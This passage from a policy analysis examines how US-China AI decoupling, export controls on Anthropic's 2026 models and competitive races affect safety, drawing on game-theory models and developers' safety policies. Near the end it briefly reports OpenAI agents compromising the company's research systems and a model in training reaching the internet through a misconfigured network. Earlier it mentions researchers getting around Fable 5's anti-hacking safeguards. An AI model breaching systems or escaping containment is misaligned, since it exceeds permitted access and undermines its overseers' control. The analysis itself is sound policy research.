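Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied worldwide, including to foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff there. American export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's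 home country, known as a "deemed export".

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Lutnick cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he did not say why the restriction was necessary. The immediate cause seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against its use for hacking. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments had not reviewed it, and Kessler said they did not have to.

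A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, while a source close to the company denied that it had ever refused to fix a problem. Anthropic maintained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other publicly available models had the same abilities that worried the government. Both sides had an interest in defending their accounts, since Anthropic wanted its product back on sale and the officials had taken a drastic step.

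The order's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet his order covered all foreigners. It was also unclear whether providing access to a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives the model's answers but not its weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. But the export rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program from deemed-export controls, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

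On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, including their foreign employees, but he kept the restriction on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional safeguard. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Hindustan Times reports that the department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

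### China's proposed limits and American moves against Chinese models

In July China's Ministry of Commerce talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the limits could cover open-weight, closed and even unreleased models. Officials also considered treating leaks and theft of the technology as national security offences and limiting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. Z.ai apparently took part in the talks too, although Nusca's text has "X.ai", the name of Elon Musk's American company.

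*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities also told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that could let the United States monitor them. Until then, the authorities had implicitly tolerated the use of American models through foreign intermediaries, so MacCarthy expects a wider crackdown. If he is right, China would be closing a route that American companies had tried and failed to close.

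Meanwhile, American officials were trying to reduce the use of Chinese models. The Defense Department and other agencies already banned them from government systems, two House committees were investigating their security risks, and the State Department had told embassies to publicise the dangers. Some state attorneys general wanted Congress to ban the models from all government devices. MacCarthy also describes a possible executive order, which could range from limits on federal purchases to a ban on high-risk uses.

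Little of this appears to have become a formal rule by early December. Chinese companies released powerful open-weight models after the July talks, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so any limits did not take effect immediately. When China restricted exports of some robots in late November, Reuters reported that limits on some AI products would follow. The American remote-access rule of November covers chips and repealed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

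That leaves the US government with a voluntary system backed by a threat. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose trusted early users. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. In June, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

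### Allies and the fear of dependence

Restrictions on models could harden rivalry by leading a country to fear depending on its rival, switch to substitutes or copy the rival's controls. They could also do so by leaving the country knowing less about what the rival's models can do.

Fear of dependence is best documented among America's allies. The June order cut off companies and governments in friendly countries from both models, and some of them had been using Mythos 5 to protect their networks. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the G7 summit as a warning against relying too much on American technology, and that European officials again called for "AI sovereignty". The partial release of 26 June went only to US institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to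 some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials and others were frustrated that they now depended on decisions made in Washington.

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, lost access even before the order, when Anthropic complied with a White House request to remove it from Project Glasswing over alleged ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* notes that the operator had only seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024. Officials were worried about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large interests in China. Yet SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, had also received access to the model. SK Telecom denied any ties to China.

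The June order changed less for China because OpenAI and Anthropic had already barred Chinese users. It may have confirmed Beijing's view that American suppliers are unreliable, but the instructions against Claude concerned surveillance, not reliability. The main effect on the rivalry may therefore be in other countries. MacCarthy argues that Washington will struggle to persuade them to give up Chinese models when American ones "might vanish overnight". Their governments might keep using both, or pay for models of their own, even if they trusted the United States more than China.

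### Substitutes, imitation and loss of sight

Restrictions can also push users towards domestic products. Chinese companies tried to benefit from OpenAI's block in 2024. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, offered 150 million free tokens, and Baidu made its best model free for the first time. In *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers*, published in the state-owned China Daily, Zhang (2024) wrote that the block would be difficult for some Chinese companies but might push them to innovate. Lu compares the block to Google's exit from China in 2010. Baidu's share of the search market rose from under 60 per cent in early 2009 to over 70 per cent in mid-2010, although some of that growth may have come before Google left.

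Chinese AI companies tried to win OpenAI's customers with free offers, but the offers don't show how many customers switched. Lu found that many developers on Chinese social media doubted that domestic models could replace OpenAI's right away. Chinese models have become far more popular since, but much of the measured growth was among American companies, which still had access to American models. Low prices and better quality are more likely explanations for that growth than the bans. Within China, the bans probably helped domestic AI companies somewhat, especially with customers who did not want to depend on an unreliable workaround.

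If customers do switch, further decoupling becomes cheaper, as it did with chips.

The evidence that China copied American controls is mostly timing. News of the July talks came less than four weeks after Lutnick's order, and the proposal, like the American controls, would restrict foreigners' access to the best models. Semafor said the proposal echoed American efforts and wrote of a "silicon curtain" around both countries' most advanced technology. But neither Semafor nor Nusca cites a Chinese official who gave the American order as a reason.

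China also had its own reasons. According to MacCarthy, its leaders feared that the United States could use advanced Chinese models to attack Chinese networks, much as American officials feared the reverse. China's idea of restricting start-up funding also had no equivalent in Lutnick's order, which suggests that China was making a broader effort to keep control of a valuable industry. The June order may have made such controls seem more acceptable without being their main cause.

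If China also restricted access to its models, American companies would lose access to cheap models, and China would weaken its claim to offer poorer countries an open alternative to American AI. That may be one reason the July proposal did not quickly become a rule.

Countries could lose the ability to study each other's models, but this has not happened yet. American and British evaluators have been able to test the leading Chinese models directly, partly because the developers publish the weights. If China kept its best models for approved users at home, foreign governments would have to rely on spies, leaks and company claims. Chinese researchers would likewise be unable to study American models directly if Beijing strictly enforced its instructions.

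Greater uncertainty about the size of its lead could make a leading developer less willing to pause, even if the lead did not shrink. A developer that knows it is six months ahead can safely pause for three. If its lead is equally likely to be two months or ten, the average is still six, but it has a 50% chance of losing first place if it pauses for three months.

Some of this uncertainty already exists, because companies don't release every model they build. A government can also share information about a model without letting foreigners use it. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September could be used for this, but if the two sides only exchanged general views on risks, neither would learn how capable the other's unreleased models are.

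### Whether the restrictions were about misuse

Limits on access might instead be a response to misuse, such as hacking, which a government would want to prevent even if it did not mind its rival succeeding. For most of the restrictions, there is some evidence of both this motive and a desire to hold the rival back.

| Restriction | Evidence of concern about misuse | Evidence of rivalry |
|---|---|---|
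| OpenAI's block, 2024 | The company had found covert influence operations; Russia, Iran and North Korea were also unsupported | Washington wanted to limit China's access to advanced AI |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, 2025 | Fear of military and intelligence use | Fear that Chinese companies would improve their own models and compete globally |
| American order, June 2026 | A report of weak safeguards; controls ended after Anthropic improved them | Suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access |
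| China's proposal, July 2026 | Fear of attacks on Chinese networks | Discussion began soon after the American order |

The evidence is most detailed for the June order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites an unnamed source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the government had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the order. Financial News (2026) relays a Washington Post report that officials began considering export controls after Anthropic gave about 50 more organisations access and took days to name them. Wired, however, found that nobody had threatened controls when the White House asked for SK Telecom's removal.

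Neither concern about misuse nor concern about China explains the order's scope well on its own. The order left Americans free to use the models, though an American criminal could do the same damage as a foreign one. It also barred Canadians and South Koreans, which was unnecessary if the concern was China. The simplest explanation is that officials wanted to stop the models' spread quickly and used export law because it was the tool they had. It allowed them to act against foreigners, and because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, the restriction affected Americans too.

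The way the order ended partly supports the misuse explanation. Washington restored access after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, whereas a government that wanted to keep Fable 5's benefits from foreigners would have left the ban in place. Washington also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so its poor relations with Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation. But lifting the order did not officially give China anything, because Anthropic's own ban remained, so the decision is better evidence of how Washington regards its allies than of how it regards its main rival.

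Concern about distillation is harder to explain by fear of misuse alone. A copied model could lack the original's safeguards, which would make it more dangerous in anyone's hands. But even if the copy were safe, American companies would object to losing customers to it, and so would officials who want to preserve the American lead. Restricting distillation can serve both to protect the public and to protect a lead, so a government's support for restrictions is weak evidence of its motives.

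Restricting American models also does less to prevent misuse as foreign ones improve. Isaac Harris, head of the Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters it was still unclear how Washington would handle Chinese models with equally dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, so Washington would need China's help to keep the most dangerous ones off the internet.

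Even a restriction meant to prevent misuse can look hostile from abroad. Lutnick gave no specific reason in his letter, so foreign governments had to guess his motives. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules for everyone. Public criteria would help allies and Beijing tell whether the United States had restricted a model because it was dangerous or because it wanted to stay ahead.

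## How rivalry affects safety in game theory and experiments

Export controls can widen a country's lead, which gives it more room for precautions. They can also make its rival more afraid of losing, which leaves the leader less room. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race that includes both effects.

### Capability, safety and enmity

In one game-theory model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

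A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Enmity covers any harm a team expects from a rival's victory and measures that harm against disaster, so it differs from the rivalry weight ψ. A state that places defeat halfway between victory and disaster has an enmity of 0.5. If it learned that disaster would be far worse than it had thought, so that defeat was only a fifth of the way from victory to disaster, its enmity would fall to 0.2 even if it disliked its rival as much as before.

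Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, that is, as long as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

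In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake it, where Δ is the gap between them and *e* is their enmity. If Δ is larger than *e*, the limit is 1. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.3. The follower's expected payoff would then be almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it let the leader win.

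Even this result is a best case, because Armstrong and colleagues use the highest stable safety level. If the follower cuts its precautions further, the leader has to cut its own too or lose, and any safety level between Δ and Δ/*e* can be stable.

### Why decoupling cuts both ways

In this model, chip controls that slow the follower raise Δ. If the controls also convince the follower that the leader means to subjugate it, they raise *e*.

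| | Gap Δ | Enmity *e* | Leader's highest safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Only the gap widens | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Only enmity deepens | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Both happen | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the gap and enmity have each grown by half, and safety has returned to its original level. Controls make the leader safer only if they increase the gap by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Once the gap is as large as the enmity, the leader can already maintain complete safety, so widening the gap further does not make it safer.

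Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the inequality above describes the follower's choice, so it includes only the follower's enmity. If the United States leads, China's fear of an American victory limits how cautious the United States can be. American hostility to China matters only through its effect on that fear. Washington could therefore sincerely see its controls as defensive, and they could still reduce safety if Beijing saw them differently.

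The model shows the direction of each effect but not which is larger, because it gives no way to convert a seven-month lead into a value of Δ or a diplomatic protest into a value of *e*. Nobody has established how many months the controls gained, and there is little evidence that they changed how either government sees the other, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

### Information and the number of teams

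Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that a team gains little by skimping on precautions, because differences in capability usually decide the race anyway. When μ is 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
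|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, because each has to choose one level of safety for all cases. A team that knows its position can drop its precautions exactly when the race is close. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, as it is here when enmity is 0.5.

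This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game, in which secrecy makes it harder for firms to slow down together, but Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once and cannot make an agreement, so information helps them only to compete. Firms that move repeatedly can also use it to check that a rival is keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. If decoupling stops the United States and China from studying each other's models, it may therefore do some good while no agreement is in prospect, but do harm once one is.

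More teams usually mean more danger, but the reverse can hold when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry into more firms raises risk, because the firms shift resources from safety to speed. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on the size of the market. It is therefore unclear whether a chip shortage would make AGI safer or more dangerous.

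### Trade in the two-state example

Trade gives each state a stake in the other's success. In the earlier example, in which two states choose between care and racing, mutual care is stable only if the rivalry weight ψ is at most 1/3. Suppose each state also receives a share τ of the other's payoff through trade, as new income that takes nothing from the other state. With τ = 0.2, two careful states each get 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2. A state that races while its rival is careful gets 5.6, and the rival gets 4.

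Each state still subtracts ψ times the other's total, which now includes income from trade. The table gives the results when ψ is 0.45.

| What the outcome is worth to a state | No trade (τ = 0) | Trade (τ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3.30 | 3.96 |
| It races, its rival is careful | 3.65 | 3.80 |
| It is careful, its rival races | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Both race | 2.20 | 2.64 |

Without trade, a state does better by racing against a careful rival, so mutual care fails. With trade it does better by staying careful, although neither government has become any less rivalrous. In effect, trade lowers the rivalry weight from ψ to

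(ψ − τ)/(1 − ψτ),

which is about 0.27 in this case. For a ψ of 0.45, mutual care is stable as long as τ is at least about 0.14.

The states may not both end up being careful, even though that outcome is stable. Each would have to be 88 per cent confident that the other would be careful, compared with 50 per cent for two states with no rivalry and no trade.

The example also assumes that trade continues whatever the states do. If racing would end it, a lone racer would get 3.65 instead of 3.80, which makes care more attractive and lowers the required confidence to about 82 per cent. A state that has already decoupled can no longer threaten to end trade. This is a reason to keep some trade, as long as the traded goods don't strengthen the rival's armed forces enough to cancel the benefit.

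Sharing the prize has a similar effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) let competing firms promise to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. A firm that loses the race then loses less, which lowers its effective enmity. Suppose the gap is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, the winner gives away half the prize, and every firm considers the donation 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls to 0.28, and the leader's highest safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain more from such a clause when the race is more dangerous.

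They admit that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise. The problem is worse between states, because no court could enforce the promise even before the race ended. Existing trade is more credible than a promise to share later, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could end that trade too.

### How much of the rush comes from rivalry

Competitors may hurry because they want the prize, or because most of the harm from an accident would fall on others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to separate these causes for competing companies. Gan models three laboratories, each of which devotes a fixed share of its compute to making AI more capable. Safety knowledge accumulates with time, so moving more slowly usually reduces the danger. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all three.

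The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, each puts half its compute into capability research. The period then lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, they would put 0.06 per cent of their compute into capability research, the period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

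A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly discount rate, a measure of their impatience. The contest sensitivity, κ, is how strongly an earlier arrival improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the laboratories' total possible gains. *Nr* appears because a laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard it creates needs a reduction three times as large before it will wait. With three laboratories, an *r* of 0.25 per cent, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, impatience and the neglected hazard account for 0.75 percentage points of the required reduction and the contest for 7.5. Under the common rule, the laboratories would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points.

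Ending the contest, so that speed no longer affected who won the prize, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, closing 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each laboratory first had to account for all the hazard it created, the chance would fall to 33 per cent, and ending the contest would then close only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the ignored hazard multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm from its speed is more easily tempted to race for a prize.

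| Share of the gap that ending the contest closes | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Contest ends first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest ends second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower level of danger, the neglected hazard is therefore the larger cause on average. If this applies to states, ending their rivalry would help but not be enough, because each government would still give too little weight to harm abroad.

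The percentages depend heavily on Gan's choices. He assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into research and sets κ to produce that result, so any part of that share not explained by impatience or neglected hazard is attributed to the contest. The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, and not from data. If the chance of catastrophe when racing is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Laboratories in the model also cannot change speed in response to each other or choose how much to spend on safety.

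In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would advance everyone's AI and add to everyone's danger. Laboratories would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Decoupling instead stops the flow of ideas between rivals. But real publication is slow and incomplete, and Gan leaves foreign rivals out of this part of the analysis.

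### Export controls and sabotage in the models

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning initially provides 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader stops, there is less and less to learn, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. In the model, hardware restrictions slow the follower's own research, and better security at the leader's laboratories slows its learning from the leader.

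| Policy | Longest pause that keeps the lead | Chance of global catastrophe with that pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Follower's own research slowed by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Its learning from the leader halved | 15.2 months | 18% |

In Gan's model, controls improve safety somewhat, but less than stopping leaks would. The comparison is uneven because halving what a follower learns may be much harder than slowing its research by a quarter, and Gan does not model the cost or feasibility of either. He also assumes that controls don't change the follower's motives, which excludes the main way they could backfire.

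The leader's own safety rules can backfire in this model. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leading country's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent if it has no rival. The same rule raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent if a follower is racing behind it. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a less careful follower catch up.

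Gan then asks how long the two countries could keep an agreement to pause. Each must be able to detect cheating early enough to restart its own programme, and monitoring must cost less than the agreement is worth. With his numbers, the agreement works only while a follower that cheated would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, which shortens the catch-up time from 12 months at the start to 6.9 after about 19 months, when the agreement stops being worthwhile.

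If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months and the agreement could not begin. Keeping a rival short of chips can therefore make an agreement easier to sustain. But if the leader expected to gain 55 per cent of control in a race instead of 50, the follower would have less to lose by cheating, and the agreement would last only about 11 months. Chip controls could easily both slow the follower and raise the leader's expected share. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs himself, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how long a treaty would last.

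There is less formal work on sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes that states deter each other by threatening sabotage, but it does not solve a game-theoretic model. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, sabotage that slowed only the leader would reduce safety. At an enmity of 0.5, narrowing the gap from 0.3 to 0.2 would lower the leader's highest safety from 0.6 to 0.4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a mutual threat could instead slow both sides, but the model cannot show this benefit because it does not include time.

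*Superintelligence Strategy* supports export controls for a different reason, comparing AI chips to the materials for weapons of mass destruction, which governments keep from rogue actors. Controls meant to keep chips from rogue actors could serve the United States and China equally and would give neither a reason to become more hostile to the other.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as companies competing over a technology. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, after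 which it could end at random. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Even in the group with the highest risk, a single unsafe choice in a nine-round race against somebody who always played safe would raise a player's expected prize from 50 units to 90.

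Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time in both groups, and 64 per cent of the time in a group the researchers added later, where the maximum risk was 10 per cent.

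They then looked for other patterns. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of making an unsafe choice next were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just made one. This was the clearest result, but it was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis they had planned in advance.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and it rose to 0.113 when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. In a simpler analysis that estimated a single effect of position across all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses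 were exploratory and show associations, not causes.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition itself makes people less careful. Only the winner could suffer a setback, whereas an AI accident could harm everybody. People playing for a few pounds may also behave differently from governments or companies. The experiment gives some support to the idea that competitors copy each other's risk-taking, but little to the specific fear that a country short of chips would neglect safety because it had fallen behind.

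### Where the assumptions fail for real states

Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications in their moratorium game, and most also apply to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. States choose only once in these games, but real governments can revise their policies and punish a rival that breaks its word. In the two-state example without trade and with a ψ of 0.45, mutual care fails if the states choose once. It is stable in a repeated game if each state would race forever after the other had raced and the chance of another round is at least 24 per cent. The chance of another round would shrink if one state seemed close to a decisive strategic advantage.

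The losing state could also keep going after the other wins and build its own dangerous AI, in which case its precautions would matter too. A disaster might hurt one state more than the other, and a government that expected to escape the worst of it would take more risks.

Treating each country as one player ignores competition between its own companies. Suppose an American leader's closest competitor is another American company, which is behind by a Δ of 0.05 and has an enmity of 0.2, while a Chinese company is behind by 0.2 and has an enmity of 0.5. The Chinese company alone would limit the leader's safety to 0.4, but the American competitor limits it to 0.25. Widening the lead over the Chinese company would therefore not raise the leader's safety, and increasing that company's enmity would not lower it until enmity passed 0.8, when the Chinese company would become the tighter limit.

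Governments also do not set the level of safety directly, because developers decide how long to test a model within whatever rules exist. Some work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, so the one-for-one trade-off between safety and speed in the score *c* − *s* does not always hold.

A country's level of enmity can change with its leadership. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face an election every four years and that ruling parties also try to stay in power. A president might sign an agreement to slow down that a successor with a higher rivalry weight would abandon, and a rival that expected this would have less reason to sign.

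## Whether decoupling changes developers' safety investment

No published study appears to isolate the effect of decoupling on safety investment, meaning the money, staff and computing power a developer devotes to making its models safe, and the delay it accepts to do so. Such a study would be difficult because developers rarely publish their safety budgets, so the evidence is indirect.

Strong evidence would show that companies affected by a chip control changed their safety work afterward and that other companies did not. Moderate evidence would show that a developer changed its safety work because of what a foreign rival did. Statements by companies or experts about competition in general are weak evidence. None of the available evidence is strong, and most of it is weak.

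### Safety policies that depend on competitors

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem in which the least careful companies would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards.

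The new version makes delay depend on competitors in two ways. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead". If competitors are close, Anthropic will delay to match their precautions, but only if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a similarly strong argument.

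The old pledge was conditional, though many people had taken it to be unconditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards.

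Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if competitors did not follow. Now it promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that its existing safeguards remain in place. But Anthropic once committed to security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models, and now it only recommends that level of security for the whole industry.

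A revision in April 2026 left more to the company's judgement. Anthropic added that it might consider pausing in other circumstances too.

OpenAI has a similar clause in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), which defines High and Critical levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. If another developer releases a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own in that area. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last.

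The two policies show that developers consider their rivals when deciding how much safety to promise, but they are weak evidence of how much safety work developers do. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and Williams and Freund already thought the company was unlikely ever to pause under the old pledge. If they were right, dropping the pledge may have changed little in practice.

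### Whether the competitor is Chinese or American

Neither company's clause mentions a country. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's closest competitors were American, as the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, while Chinese models had trailed the frontier by seven months on average.

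The old escape clause also suggests that Anthropic had a domestic rival in mind. In it, Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would press the US government for regulation to reduce the risk. American regulation can restrain an American company much more easily than a Chinese one. This is only an inference, and Anthropic's leaders plainly worry about China as well.

If Anthropic's nearest competitor is American, chip controls will do little to trigger its promise to delay, because holding DeepSeek back would not give Anthropic a significant lead over OpenAI.

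Decoupling could make Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors either easier or harder to trigger. The promise requires strong evidence about every company that will soon have a highly capable model. If controls kept DeepSeek from reaching that point soon, Anthropic would need evidence only about its American competitors. But if DeepSeek stayed close despite the controls, decoupling could make it harder to learn what precautions DeepSeek took, and Anthropic might never have the evidence it needs.

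A Chinese company could more easily trigger OpenAI's clause, since one release is enough. A Chinese open-weight model with High cyber capability and few safeguards would give OpenAI a reason to relax its own safeguards. Controls that delayed such a model would also delay that reason. OpenAI has to announce any relaxation, so outsiders could check whether a Chinese release had prompted it. If one had, that would be moderate evidence that foreign rivalry reduces safety work.

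### OpenAI's pauses between July and September 2026

OpenAI slowed down four times in the summer and early autumn of 2026, when competition was intense. Two of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

| Start | What OpenAI stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Reinforcement learning on its newest models for release, for two weeks | Its agents had compromised its research systems |
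| 7 August | Work on the Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not met the company's safety standard |

OpenAI's explanations concern its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new measures to Astra's abilities and the attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model counts as critical if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the September halt came after a model exploited a badly configured part of the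 network.

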